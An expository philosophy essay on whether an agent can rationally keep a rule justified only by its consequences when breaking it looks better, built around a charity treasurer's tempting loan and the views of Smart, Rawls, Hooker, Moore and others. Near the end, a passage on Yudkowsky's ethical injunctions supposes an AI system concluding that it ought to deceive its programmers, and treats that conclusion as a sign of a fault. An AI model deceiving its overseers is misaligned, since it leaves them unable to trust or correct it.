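# Can an agent keep a rule when it knows that breaking it would be better in this case?

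## What it means to keep a rule for the sake of its results

Many of the rules people live by are valuable only for their results. A speed limit is worth having because it reduces road deaths, and a dieter's rule against second helpings is worth having if it helps the dieter lose weight. What should a person do when breaking such a rule would serve its purpose better than keeping it? The question arises for moral philosophers who judge conduct by its consequences, for lawyers when a statute works against its purpose in the case before the court, and for theorists of rational choice when a plan looks worse once the time comes to carry it out. The philosopher George Berkeley answered in 1712 that the good of mankind decides which rules to frame, but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, 2003).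 It is less clear that someone who understands why a rule exists can act that way.

The treasurer of a small charity that feeds people in her town is the only person who can sign for its £40,000 fund, and she follows a rule never to borrow from it. One Friday a neighbour has until five o'clock to pay £2,000 or lose her place on a nursing course and wait a year for the next one. The treasurer would gladly lend her the money from her own savings, but she can't withdraw them until Monday. If she took £2,000 from the fund now and put it back on Monday, the neighbour could start her course and no one would be harmed. The charity has no bills to pay before Monday, and nobody would ever find out about the loan.

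### Why rules misfire

A rule uses an easily recognised feature as a stand-in for what the rule-maker cares about. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal theorist Frederick Schauer (1991) gives the example of a minimum driving age. Legislators who set it at sixteen want responsible drivers, but age is only a rough sign of responsibility. The rule therefore covers too many cases, because it keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road, and too few, because it lets reckless adults drive. Similarly, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear or a pig.

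The treasurer's rule is also both too strict and too lax for its purpose, which is to keep the money safe for the people it is meant to feed. It forbids Friday's loan, which endangers nothing, and it permits her to leave the fund in a bank that might fail.

She could try to write a finer rule, or drop the rule and simply aim to do what is best for the charity. Alexander (2005), in *Introduction to the Symposium on the Rationality of Rule-Following*, explains why this often makes matters worse. Lawyers use the word "standard" for an instruction to do what is reasonable or fair. In principle, a standard never gives the wrong result, but people who try to follow one make mistakes, disagree and fail to coordinate. A rule gives clear guidance because it is blunt. Adding exceptions also has a drawback. The moral philosopher Brad Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*,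 points out that rules become harder to teach and learn as they grow more numerous and complicated.

Some invented figures show how a blunt rule can have better results than judging each case. Suppose that during her time in the post the treasurer will come across twenty loans that look safe and kind. Eighteen of them are, and each does £500 worth of good. The other two go wrong and cost the charity £10,000 each. If she borrows whenever a loan looks safe, she does £9,000 of good and £20,000 of harm, a net loss of £11,000. If she never borrows, she gives up the good loans but avoids that loss.

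### Rules of thumb and binding rules

An agent can have a rule in two quite different ways. A *rule of thumb* is a guide that the agent uses to save effort or avoid error, and drops when it knows the guide is wrong in the case at hand. Hurd (2005), in *Law-Abiding Anarchist*, describes social and legal rules as sources of moral advice for people in doubt about what they ought to do. Such advice is of little use once the doubt is gone. A *binding rule* is one that the agent keeps even when it judges that breaking it would better serve the rule's purpose. Schauer calls rules of thumb "transparent", because a decision-maker looks through them to their purpose, and binding rules "opaque".

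Schauer's best example of a binding rule is the United States Constitution's minimum age of thirty for senators. Congress might conclude that thirty-five now comes closer to the maturity the framers had in mind, and use that age instead. Schauer thinks most people would say Congress had simply done something wrong, however good its reasoning about maturity.

On most days nobody could tell which kind of rule the treasurer has, since both kinds lead her to leave the money alone. *Three Concepts of Rules* (Moore, 1991) summarizes Schauer's account, on which a rule's strength depends on how far what it requires differs from what the agent would have done without it. For the treasurer, what the rule requires differs from what she would otherwise do only on a day like this Friday.

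Schauer also describes an intermediate way of deciding, "rule-sensitive particularism", in which the agent judges each case on its merits but counts the value of having the rule among them. The treasurer would ask whether donors might hear of the loan and stop giving, and whether one loan would make the next one easier. Many tempting breaches turn out to have worse results than keeping the rule once she counts these effects. In an *exception case*, breaking the rule has better results even after the agent has counted the effects of the breach on the rule itself. Friday's loan is, by stipulation, an exception case.

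Alexander (1991), in *The Gap*, argues that a rule could not itself contain an instruction to reason like this. A rule such as "follow me unless the reasons for following me are outweighed" would be nearly useless as a rule, because the agent would have to return to the case-by-case judgement that the rule was there to replace.

A binding rule need not be absolute, though. Hooker, who defends binding moral rules, adds an overriding rule to prevent disasters, so that nobody has to keep a minor promise when doing so would let someone die. A year's wait for a nursing course is a real loss but not a disaster, so this exception would not allow the treasurer to break the rule.

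### What makes an act right, and how to decide

Consequentialists, who hold that results are what matters in morality, disagree about the role of rules. According to *act consequentialism*, the right act is the one with the best results among those open to the agent. According to *rule consequentialism*, an act is right if it accords with the rules that have the best results. J. J. C. Smart (1956) drew this contrast in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* as one between "extreme" and "restricted" utilitarianism. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that counts only well-being as good. Richard Brandt introduced the labels "act" and "rule" a few years later.

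Both theories supply an account of what makes an act right (a *criterion of rightness*), but not yet a way of thinking that an agent uses to choose (a *decision procedure*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* illustrates the difference with golf. Physics governs the flight of the ball, but golfers do not calculate forces before they swing. Similarly, total return makes an investment good, but buying an index fund may be a better way to choose investments than trying to forecast returns.

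Almost all act consequentialists deny that people should decide by working out the results of each option. People often lack the facts, and gathering them can take more effort than it is worth. Hooker imagines someone who spends months comparing two cheap bicycles while losing forty-five minutes every working day by walking. People may also be biased. Smart gives the example of an unhappily married man considering divorce, who will probably exaggerate his own misery and underestimate the harm to his children. Deciding this way may also undermine trust, since few people would rely on a neighbour who was ready to lie or steal whenever he calculated that doing so would have better results. This last argument is more controversial than the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists D. H. Hodgson among those who think trust would collapse in a society where everyone decided this way,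 and Peter Singer and David Lewis among those who think it would survive.

Act consequentialists usually recommend deciding by familiar rules: do not lie, do not steal, keep promises. Following these rules can sometimes mean doing what is wrong by the act-consequentialist criterion. In an example from Hooker, a boss asks an employee whether she left work early the day before. She did, but nobody saw her leave, and a lie would spare them both some friction. If she follows the rule against lying, she tells the truth, which is wrong by the criterion because a lie would have better results.

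A rule in a decision procedure can be binding or just a rule of thumb. Smart thought that moral rules should only be rules of thumb, and he called it "rule-worship" to keep one when breaking it is known to be better. But an act consequentialist might well want people to treat some rules as binding, because a rule that people drop whenever they feel sure does little to protect them when they are sure but wrong. The difficulty arises when a rule is binding but justified only by its results.

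### Four claims

Applied to the treasurer, the trouble comes down to four claims.

1. Treating the rule as binding has the best results.
2. Those results are the only reason for the rule.
3. In this case the agent knows that breaking the rule is better, effects on the rule included.
4. A rational agent does what it knows best serves its aims.

Claims 1 and 3 are compatible, because never borrowing can have better results than borrowing whenever a loan looks safe, even though Friday's loan is one of the eighteen good ones. The conflict begins with claim 4. The treasurer aims to do good with and for the charity, and she knows that the loan does more good than leaving the money alone, so if she is rational, she makes the loan. Claim 2 rules out the obvious reply that borrowing is wrong in itself or that she owes the donors obedience whatever the results.

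Claim 4 undermines the benefits described in claim 1. If the treasurer will borrow whenever she knows that borrowing is better, her rule has become "never borrow unless I know it is better", which is a rule of thumb. The benefits in claim 1 depended on her being unwilling to act on such judgements. One was protection from the two bad loans, which she will also think she knows to be safe. The other was the confidence of donors, who gave because they believed she never borrowed, and who would want audits and a second signature if they understood how she decides. She loses these benefits by being willing to borrow in such cases. No single loan causes the loss, and a secret one certainly does not, so she can count every effect of Friday's breach, as claim 3 requires, without including it.

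So, strictly speaking, the four claims cannot all be true of a rational treasurer who keeps her rule. Someone could accept all four and conclude that the best results go to people who are not fully rational, or who do not believe that only results matter. Philosophers call a theory self-effacing when people would better achieve its aims if they stopped believing it. Anyone who wants the treasurer to be rational, clear-sighted and reliable has to reject or amend at least one of the claims.

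Claim 4 is the hardest to give up, because something very like it seems to be part of what "rational" means. The chapter *Reasons and rationality* defends the principle that rationality requires a person to intend to do what she believes she ought to do. A treasurer who thought "I ought to make this loan" but did not intend to make it would be inconsistent. Shapiro's dissertation *Rules and Practical Reasoning* (1996) poses a dilemma in which any rule that serves as a means to an end seems either irrational to follow or irrelevant. If the balance of reasons is against conforming, it is irrational to conform, and if the balance favours conforming, the agent should do the act for those reasons, so the rule adds nothing.

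Punishment does not remove the difficulty. A charity can dismiss treasurers who borrow from it, but Alexander notes that sanctions do not deter people who break rules in secret. Fear of dismissal would also give the treasurer a selfish reason to leave the money alone, which does not answer her question of whether leaving it alone is right.

### Three ways for a rule to be unstable

Writers on this subject often describe such rules as unstable, and the word covers three different troubles.

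The difficulty can be that the agent has no reason left to comply. Alexander has this in mind when he warns that a rule will "collapse" into a standard if the person subject to it has no reason to follow it against her own view of the right thing to do. Only a justification can resolve this difficulty. It must either give the treasurer a reason to leave the money alone on Friday itself, even granting claim 3, or show that a rational person does not need a new reason for each act that falls under a rule she was right to adopt. Another argument for having adopted the rule would not help, because she already accepts that it was worth adopting.

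"Unstable" can also mean that the agent cannot bring itself to comply, even if it has reason to. Alexander writes of "psychological instability" in officials who understand why they should punish every breach and yet find it hard to punish someone who, they admit, did the correct thing. The treasurer may find it just as hard to turn her neighbour away over a rule that she believes is doing no good that day. The solution to this problem has to be psychological, some habit, feeling or way of committing oneself that keeps the agent complying when it seems to have no more reason to. Shapiro (2005), in *The Rationality of Rule-Guided Behavior*, questions the assumption that people who have adopted a rule remain free to break it each time, and suggests that adopting a rule constrains the future self. If he is right about how people work, the treasurer may be able to comply on Friday. It would take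 further argument to show that her compliance was rational, because a treasurer whose upbringing makes her feel sick at the thought of touching the fund would also comply reliably, and she may have no reason to.

Finally, a rule is unstable if exceptions accumulate until the rule is gone. Moore reports a conceptual version of this from Schauer, who argues that if "Don't kill" is open to any number of exceptions that nobody has formulated in advance, whoever applies it is free to make up new rules along the way, and no rule is left. The treasurer's rule could instead disappear over time. Suppose she lends £2,000 in March for a nursing course and £3,000 in May for a van, and by the autumn she is lending regularly. If Friday's loan would set off that sequence, and the sequence would end badly, then the loan was never an exception case, because its effects on the rule were worse than she thought.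 But the rule can wear away even if no loan makes the next one more tempting, because the argument that justified the loan in March is still good in May, and she will find it just as convincing. An answer to this problem has to show where the exceptions stop. It could identify a feature of Friday's case that later cases will lack and that she can recognise without repeating the whole calculation, or it could offer evidence that people can make one exception and go on keeping the rule.

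## Smart's charge of rule worship

If the treasurer leaves the money alone on Friday, she knows that the loan would have done more good. J. J. C. Smart's 1956 article is the best-known argument that she would be making a mistake. Smart was writing against philosophers such as Stephen Toulmin, who held that people should choose rules by their results and then do what the rules require. He allowed that many of his contemporaries might think about morality this way, but called it "monstrous" as an account of how it is rational to think.

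### The argument

Smart considers a rule that has the best possible results in 99% of the cases it covers. He agrees that anyone who is short of time, or too involved to be impartial, should follow it. He then describes an agent who has worked out the results of keeping and breaking the rule, has perfect faith in the impartiality of her calculations, and knows that breaking it this time will have better results. Smart thinks she makes the rule into an idol if she keeps it anyway and causes avoidable suffering.

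He does not set out his reasoning in steps, but it comes to four premises.

1. The rule is worth having because keeping it usually has the best results.
2. This fact gives an agent a reason to keep the rule in a particular case only because it is evidence that keeping it will have the best results there.
3. The agent already knows that in her case breaking the rule will have better results.
4. She has a reason to do what has the best results.

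It follows that she has a reason to break the rule and no reason to keep it.

Smart's opponents accept premise 1, and premise 3 is stipulated for the sake of argument. Smart expects it to hold only rarely, because the agent must count less obvious effects such as the damage to other people's faith in moral rules. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2. Smart says he can understand "it has the best results" as a reason for an act, but not "it belongs to a class of acts that usually have the best results". He compares the second reason to picking a man to play for Australia because all his brothers have. The brothers' record would help selectors who had never seen him play, but they could set it aside after watching him for a season.

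The rule of the road looks like a counterexample. It makes no difference whether a country drives on the left or the right, so the only reason to keep left in Britain seems to be that this is the rule. Smart replies by imagining a country of "super-anarchists" who always do the opposite of what they are told. A driver there who knew that the rule was to keep left should expect others to keep right, and so should keep right too. The rule matters to drivers because it helps them predict what other drivers will do.

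Another common reply is that things would go badly if everyone broke the rule. Smart addressed this in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), of which he wrote the first half. By then he thought that his 1956 article contained "bad errors" and recommended a revised version, but he repeated the charge of rule worship. He grants that it may well be better for everyone to keep a rule than for nobody to keep it, but points out that some people might keep it while others don't. The treasurer is choosing only whether she herself will borrow, not whether all treasurers will. If her loan would lead others to borrow, that is one of its effects, and in an exception case she has already counted it.

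### The altered almanac

John Stuart Mill compared moral rules to the nautical almanac, the book of tables sailors used to find their position. Sailors do not work out the tables at sea, and Mill thought that sensible people likewise go through life with their minds made up on the common questions of right and wrong. Some readers took this as support for binding moral rules. Smart thinks it supports only rules of thumb. He also thinks the comparison is misleading, because the almanac always agrees with a correct calculation, so a sailor who trusts it never meets an exception.

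So Smart supposes instead that the sun, moon and planets occasionally behaved irregularly, so that the almanac gave the right position only 99% of the time, while a long calculation from the original data always gave it. Sailors with no time for the calculation would sensibly use the almanac. A sailor prone to arithmetic mistakes might sensibly use it even after calculating a different answer. But a sailor who had done the calculation and was sure of it would be a fool to steer by the almanac anyway. Smart also imagines a crew who revere their almanac so much that they throw overboard anyone who mentions calculating.

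The example is persuasive partly because the almanac has only one use, telling sailors where they are. Nobody else's plans depend on the sailor following the tables, so he loses nothing by being willing to depart from them when he really knows better. The treasurer's rule has a second use, because donors rely on her keeping it. That gives her a good reason to have a binding rule, but it does not refute Smart, because on Friday she can make the loan in secret and keep the donors' trust.

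### The desert-island promise

Smart's next example also involves trust. On a desert island, he promises a dying friend that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he decides that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it would not weaken anyone's faith in promises.

Smart does count some bad effects of breaking the promise. It would slightly weaken his habit of keeping promises. He would also have to lie whenever anyone asked what the dying man had wanted, and he is a habitual truth-teller. He thinks he ought to give the hospital the money anyway, because the good it could do outweighs these effects.

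He is less sure about a similar case with smaller benefits. During a drought the authorities ban the watering of gardens, and a man secretly waters some flowers that he gives anonymously to a home for old ladies. The water he uses makes no difference to the supply. But he will find it harder to urge others to obey the ban, and the resulting harm may be as great as the pleasure the flowers give. Smart concludes that there are two sides to the question.

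Smart admits that in practice he is "pretty sure" he would keep the promise. He also admits that if someone found out he had broken it, say from a note washed ashore in a bottle, that person would be right to condemn him, even though he had done the right thing.

He can say this consistently because he judges acts separately from praise and blame, a distinction he takes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. An act is right if it has the best results, and the same test applies separately to praising or blaming it. In another of his examples, a man dives into a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and saves a stranger, who turns out to be Hitler. The rescue was wrong by Smart's criterion, but he would still praise the rescuer, because praise encourages people to save the drowning, and the next person saved may be Churchill.

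Smart would therefore accept that the habit that led a treasurer to turn her neighbour away might be one of the best a treasurer can have, and that the donors ought to praise her for it. His only objection would be that her act was wrong. This comes close to conceding that treating a rule as binding can have the best results, and it narrows the charge of rule worship. A person whose habit of rule-keeping is firm enough to survive exception cases is a rule worshipper only if she believes that keeping the rule in those cases is the right thing to do. Act consequentialists such as Peter Railton can likewise reject rule consequentialism while agreeing that people should seldom decide by calculating results.

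None of this helps the treasurer decide. She will probably leave the money alone, but she can't treat that prediction as a reason for doing so. The prospect of blame is not much of a guide either, since Smart holds that people may rightly blame her for doing what she ought to do. If she accepts his theory and is still free to choose, she should make the loan.

### Why not write the exception into the rule?

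A rule consequentialist could agree with Smart about Friday's loan and change the rule to permit it, but enough changes of this kind would turn rule consequentialism into act consequentialism.

The quickest way to turn rule-following into act consequentialism is to add "do what has the best results" to the list of rules. Toulmin held that when two rules conflict, people may argue the case on its merits. Smart points out that the new rule would conflict with another rule whenever keeping that rule failed to have the best results. In those cases people could go by the merits, exactly as an act consequentialist would.

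In a 1965 book, the philosopher David Lyons reached a similar conclusion by adding exceptions one at a time. As Smart and Williams report his argument, if breaking a rule would have the best results in some case, that is evidence that the rule should be changed to "keep the rule except in circumstances of this kind". The same reasoning applies to the amended rule, and so on until there are no more exceptions to add. The final rules require the same acts as act consequentialism in every case. Philosophers call theories that agree in this way "extensionally equivalent".

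This treatment seems not to work for some rules, because breaches of them do harm only when there are many. Lyons deals with these rules by counting what other people have already done as part of the circumstances. Suppose that a lawn recovers overnight if no more than fifty people have walked across it during the day. The rule "Keep off the grass once fifty people have crossed it today" still protects the lawn, and it permits fifty harmless short cuts that "Keep off the grass" forbids. Smart thinks the method needs some adjustment when each person must choose without knowing what the others will do.

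Smart also suspects that Lyons's conclusion could be stronger. However many exceptions people write into a rule, unforeseen circumstances can still arise in which following it may have worse results than breaking it. Only the rule "maximise probable benefit" avoids this problem, so a rule consequentialism that matched act consequentialism in every case would consist of that one rule.

Lyons's argument assumes, however, that the best rules are those that would have the best results if people followed them perfectly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hooker replies that rule consequentialists should instead compare the results of teaching the rules and having people accept them. Rules take effort to teach, and people have to remember them and apply them under temptation. In Hooker's example, a simple code is worth *n* once people have accepted it, but teaching it subtracts 1. A more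 complicated code is worth *n* + 5 once accepted, but teaching it subtracts 7. The simple code is better because its net value is *n* − 1 and the complicated code's is *n* − 2, even though people who had already mastered the complicated code would do more good.

An exception can also do harm by giving people an excuse. Treasurers whose rule let them borrow when a loan was safe would also borrow when it merely looked safe. A narrower exception that was easy to recognise and hard to abuse might pass Hooker's test. If it did, the rule should include it.

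This is a good answer to Lyons. It shows that the best rules to teach can forbid some acts that would have the best results, so rule consequentialism need not turn into act consequentialism. But forbidding those acts exposes the theory to Smart's charge. The treasurer may agree that the charity should teach its treasurers never to borrow, because a rule with more exceptions would be harder to learn and easier to abuse. On Friday, though, she already understands the exception and is applying it correctly. Making this loan would not require anyone to teach a more complicated rule. The difficulty of teaching the exception and the risk of abuse are reasons to leave it out of the rule, but she still needs a reason to obey the rule that results.

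Critics therefore present rule consequentialists with a dilemma. If the rules include every useful exception, the theory is only a roundabout form of act consequentialism. If the rules stay simple, people must sometimes follow a rule when breaking it would have better results, even though the rule is justified only by its results. That seems incoherent. Defenders have offered three replies to the charge of incoherence.

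### Rawls on the rules of a practice

The year before Smart's article appeared, Rawls (1955) argued in *Two Concepts of Rules* that philosophers go wrong by treating all rules as summaries of past decisions. On the "summary" view, people find that a certain kind of act usually turns out best, and they record the finding as a rule to save time. Anyone may then ask whether the rule is right for the present case. The rules of a practice, by contrast, create the activity they govern. For example, a person can swing a piece of wood without the rules of baseball but cannot strike out without them.

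In baseball a batter is out after three strikes. If he asks for a fourth because it would be best on the whole this time, people will suppose he is joking. If he thinks the game would be better with four strikes, he can propose changing the rules, but he cannot give that as a reason for staying at the plate. Rawls thinks promising works the same way. Its purpose is to have people give up their freedom to act on what seems best later, so that others can plan. Someone who explains a broken promise by saying only that breaking it was best on the whole does not understand what a promise is. The practice does accept certain excuses, including that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences.

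Rawls's approach works well for people who design institutions. He imagines an institution called "telishment", in which officials may stage the trial of an innocent man whenever they believe it would benefit society. A single case may look attractive if it is described vaguely enough, but a society that set up telishment would have to give somebody this power and would have no good way to check how they used it. People would no longer know whether a convicted man was guilty, and they would fear that the same might happen to them. The charity's trustees could reason in the same way about a treasurer with the power to lend whenever she saw fit, and refuse to create such a post.

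The treasurer's own question is harder to dismiss. The batter cannot get what he wants by ignoring the rules, because a fourth strike is worth nothing unless the umpire allows it. But if the treasurer breaks her rule, the £2,000 will still pay for the nursing course, just as Smart's hospital can use the dead man's fortune. She may understand that her post gives her no right to lend the money, and that "it was for the best" would be no defence before the trustees, and still ask whether to lend it.

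Rawls considers a case very like Smart's, in which a son makes a promise to his dying father about the family estate and nobody else knows of it. On Rawls's view, the son has made a promise and so is not allowed to weigh the results of breaking it. He may perhaps ask whether the practice of promising should allow people to break secret promises when that would be best. He will find that it should not, because nobody could then give or ask for a kind of promise that people value. So he will not want to change the practice, and Rawls concludes that he must keep his word. But the son can want the practice to stay as it is and still break this promise, because a secret breach would not change the practice. Rawls needs some further reason for the son to do what the practice requires, and an agent who cares only about results will not find one in the results of a secret breach.

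Rawls himself says that practices define relatively few of the acts of moral life and that his account fits law better. It does not fit the dieter's rule against second helpings, since a second helping is the same act whether or not anyone has a rule about it.

### Hooker's denial of a duty to maximise the good

Smart's charge, made in Smart and Williams, depends on the assumption that rule consequentialists favour rules because they ultimately care about human happiness. He asks why they would then keep a rule when breaking it would do more for happiness.

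Hooker rejects the assumption. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes rule consequentialism as only two claims: that results alone should decide which rules to have, and that these rules determine which acts are wrong. Neither claim implies that each person has an overriding duty to do as much good as possible, and a rule consequentialist need not have that aim. She may want above all to act in impartially defensible ways, and believe that following impartially justified rules is how to do so. Such a person can coherently keep a rule when breaking it would have better results.

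The argument for the theory also has to change. A philosopher who argues that we should judge acts by rules because only results matter still seems committed to maximising the good. Hooker concedes that his defence is weaker for anyone who starts from that commitment. He argues instead that rule consequentialism does better than its rivals at fitting our moral convictions and explaining them by a single impartial principle.

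This clears the theory of contradiction, but Law (1999) argues that the same move makes rule consequentialism hard to motivate and justify. Law asks why results alone should determine the rules if the theory has no underlying concern to maximise the good. Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, accepts that Hooker has answered the usual objection but raises another about moral reasons. Rule consequentialists rank codes of rules by how much good they would produce, which suggests that more good is better. It is natural to think that there is also more moral reason to do an act if it would produce more good. If so, when breaking a rule would produce the most good, there is most moral reason to break it, whatever the agent's motives.

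Rajczi does not think this is fatal. Rule consequentialists could say that some moral reasons come from something other than the amount of good an act produces. Derek Parfit's version of the theory, for instance, tells people to follow the rules with the best results because those are the only rules everyone could rationally will to be universal laws. Rajczi says this view may well be coherent but is no longer consequentialist in an important sense, because results are not its ultimate explanation of why the rules are right.

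The treasurer could use Hooker's reply if she cared about acting in ways that are impartially defensible. She would then have a reason to leave the money alone on Friday, even though the loan would have better results. But the results of having the rule would no longer be her only reason for keeping it. If they are her only reason, Hooker has shown that other people can keep such rules without contradicting themselves, but not how she can. His exception for disasters does not answer Smart's charge either, since Smart objects to keeping a rule when doing so leads to any avoidable misery.

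### Copp on what morality is for

David Copp replies to Smart in *The Rule Worship and Idealization Objections Revisited and Resisted* (2020) by arguing that rule consequentialism is a "second-order" theory, based on a view of the nature and point of morality. He argues that it is not fundamentally a rival to act consequentialism or to theories on which some acts are wrong whatever their results, and that it might be used to decide between them.

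Suppose the point of morality is to enable people to rely on one another. A code that forbids treasurers to borrow would serve this purpose better than one that leaves it to their judgement. Friday's loan would then be wrong because it violates a code that serves morality's purpose, even though the loan would do no harm. On this account, someone who calls the loan wrong is applying a view about what wrongness is, and need not revere a rule for its own sake.

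Hooker objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a view about morality's function itself needs support, and that we should test it by how well it fits our considered moral judgements. Even if Copp is right about what morality is for, the treasurer can still wonder why she should avoid doing wrong when it would help her neighbour and hurt nobody. She has an answer if she cares about morality for some reason besides its results. Smart had already conceded the word "morality" to opponents who wanted to keep it for something narrower than the question of how it is most rational to act.

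## When an agent should distrust its finding that this is the exception

Smart's charge is against an agent who knows that breaking the rule will have better results. Most people who break a rule for a good cause only believe this, and such beliefs are often wrong. In the most modest defence of rule-keeping, we therefore accept that only results matter and reject only claim 3, that the treasurer knows the loan is better. She has concluded that it is, but her conclusion may be poor evidence that it is. If so, she should leave the money alone for the sake of the results.

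### How often a reported exception is real

A fairly careful person can be wrong most of the time when she thinks she has found an exception. As an invented example, suppose that treasurers get 10,000 chances to borrow and that borrowing would be better in 100 of them. They correctly identify 90 of those 100 as exceptions. They also mistake 5% of the other 9,900 cases for exceptions, which is 495 cases. So they think they have found an exception 585 times and are right 90 times, or about 15% of the time.

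Whether to act on such a report also depends on the gain from borrowing in a real exception, *G*, and the loss from borrowing in any other case, *L*. Borrowing on all 585 reports gains 90*G* and loses 495*L*, so it yields a net gain only if *G* is more than 5.5 times *L*.

Reducing false reports would help much more than spotting more of the real exceptions. If the treasurers spotted all 100 real exceptions, their reports would still be right only about 17% of the time. If the rate of false reports fell from 5% to 0.1% instead, there would be about ten false reports and 90 true ones, so a report would be right about 90% of the time. Borrowing would then be worthwhile whenever the gain was more than about a ninth of the loss.

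Even 90% accuracy can be too low. In the earlier example of twenty loans, nine in ten were safe, but a treasurer who made them all did more harm than good because each bad loan lost twenty times what a good one gained. With those stakes, she would have to be right more than 95% of the time to do more good than harm.

The philosopher G. E. Moore drew a more sweeping conclusion in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He accepted that breaking a generally useful rule is sometimes best, but thought that "we can never know which those cases are" and so we should never break it. He reasoned that in any given case, the rule is more likely to be useful than we are to be right that it isn't.

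If gains and losses are equal, the first set of figures supports Moore. Treasurers who always keep the rule do the better thing in 99% of cases, while those who borrow whenever they get a report do so in about 95%. With the lower rate of false reports, though, the second group does the better thing in 99.8% of cases. Moore also compares only the probabilities, not the stakes. If a loan might save a life and could cost the charity at most a few hundred pounds, a 15% chance of being right would be enough reason to make it.

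Moore restricts his advice to rules that are both generally useful and generally practised. He does not extend it to useful rules that most people ignore or bad customs that most people follow.

In Smart and Williams, Smart replies that Moore exaggerates both the usefulness of rules and the mind's tendency to unconscious bias, and that Moore's argument from probability is faulty in detail. But he does not call Moore a rule worshipper. Moore wants people to keep rules because they can't tell when breaking them would be better, while Smart objects to keeping a rule when one can tell.

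### Errors that favour the agent

So far we have assumed that false reports come at the same rate whatever the treasurer wants. In practice they probably come more often when she wants to break the rule. Moore points out that when we consider breaking a rule, it is generally because we strongly desire something that breaking it would bring. The treasurer works out whether the fund is safe to lend because somebody she likes needs £2,000 by five o'clock.

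Smart's example of a man considering divorce shows how such errors add up. Exaggerating his own misery counts in favor of the divorce, and so does underestimating the harm to his children and to general faith in marriage vows, whereas random errors would fall on both sides. Smart concludes that the man will probably come closer to the best results by trusting common-sense morality than by thinking as a utilitarian. Smart later gave a similar example of a man who informally promises to take one job and is then offered another at higher pay. This man is likely to underestimate the harm of breaking his word and overestimate the good he could do in the better-paid job.

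Suppose the treasurer wrongly finds an exception 1% of the time when a stranger asks for a loan and 20% of the time when a friend does. If the other figures are the same as in the first set, her findings of an exception are right about 48% of the time for strangers and 4% of the time for friends. The thought "this loan is safe" may feel the same in both cases, but it is far less likely to be true when a friend is asking.

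The treasurer would make no money from Friday's loan, but she would avoid an awkward refusal and earn her neighbour's gratitude. She is also face to face with the neighbour, and the people the fund feeds are absent. A rule for people with biases like these could be stricter where the agent or her friends stand to benefit. It might let her decide about strangers on her own but require a second signature for anyone she knows.

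### Yudkowsky's rules for untrustworthy minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, based a general argument for rules on this kind of bias in two blog posts from October 2008. In the first, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that they are acting for their group when they are serving themselves. A revolutionary may sincerely think he would govern better than the corrupt rulers he wants to overthrow, and then become corrupt once in power. Yudkowsky compares such a mind to corrupted hardware, and argues that a person who knows his mind works this way should treat the thought "it would be best for everyone if I took over" as weak evidence that it would be.

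Yudkowsky's remedy is a rule that sounds odd. For the tribe's sake, it forbids anyone to take power by cheating, even if the tribe would be better off as a result. "Even if it *seems* that the tribe would be better off" would be more accurate, but someone who wrongly believed that his cheating would help the tribe would think this version didn't apply to him, because he would take the benefit to be real. Yudkowsky therefore words the rule to apply even when the benefit is real, although his reason for having it is that people misjudge.

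Yudkowsky then considers a philosopher who stipulates that pushing one innocent person in front of a train is certain to save five others. One reply is that no human can have the knowledge the example assumes. Yudkowsky develops this reply at length, but says it seems to him a dodge, since people can be forced to make such choices. He regards his argument as consequentialism applied to ways of thinking, and does not think moral prohibitions are right in themselves. He would not extend the principle to a society of artificial agents that made well-calibrated estimates. Creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimated the harm they did to others by helping themselves, would need the opposite rule to keep them from refusing to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

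The argument can do without the conjecture about evolution. It needs only the premise that people's errors tend to favour them, whatever the cause.

In his second post, Yudkowsky calls these rules "ethical injunctions" and gives another reason for having them. Some kinds of act usually turn out well but occasionally end in disaster, for reasons the agent left out of the calculation. His main example is self-deception. A comforting false belief may do no harm for years, until the believer finds a lump and prays instead of going to a doctor.

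Even if an agent allows for bias and hidden disasters when calculating which action is best, Yudkowsky argues, the corrected calculation may be biased too. He has noticed that people who think they have outgrown their moral rules always want to relax them and never to make them stricter, which would be surprising if they were correcting mistakes. He also warns against waiting until one is tempted to break a rule before deciding whether one has outgrown it. Likewise, he would want an unfinished AI system to shut itself down without reconsidering if it ever concluded that it ought to deceive its programmers, because that conclusion would probably be the result of a fault.

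These answers partly undermine the treasurer's arithmetic. If she allows herself to borrow when the gain is more than 5.5 times the possible loss, she will be inclined to estimate Friday's gain at six times the loss. She would do better to decide in advance, when nobody is asking for money, how large a gain would be enough and what evidence she would need.

But Yudkowsky doubts that he can endorse injunctions that hold whatever a person knows. One of his own forbids killing an innocent person who has helped you. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs boarded a ferry to sink the deuterium it was carrying for the German atomic programme. A watchman discovered them, believed their story that they were escaping the Gestapo, and let them stay. The saboteurs did not warn him because they thought it might endanger the mission, and eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky thinks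 Germany probably would not have built a bomb even with the deuterium, but he says he cannot condemn what the saboteurs did.

### Why trust the rule more than the judgement?

A treasurer who is bad at judging loans may still be trustworthy when she judges that a rule against loans is a good one. Alexander considers whether people who are fallible about particular cases are equally fallible when they make rules. He thinks they are not, because the rule-maker may know more than the person who applies the rule, or may be deciding in better conditions. Trustees drafting a rule can find out what happened at other charities whose treasurers borrowed, which the treasurer can't do between four and five on a Friday afternoon.

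The time of action also has advantages for judgement, however. Sherwin, in *Temporally Extended Practical Rationality and the Ethics of Belief*, compares what a person can see when she forms an intention and when it is time to act. Planning ahead reduces bias in favour of striking or emotionally charged facts, but she has more evidence when it is time to act. On Friday the treasurer knows who wants the money, how much, for how long and what bills are due. She knew none of this when she adopted the rule. Alexander's answer works only if the pressure of the moment distorts her judgement more than the new facts improve it.

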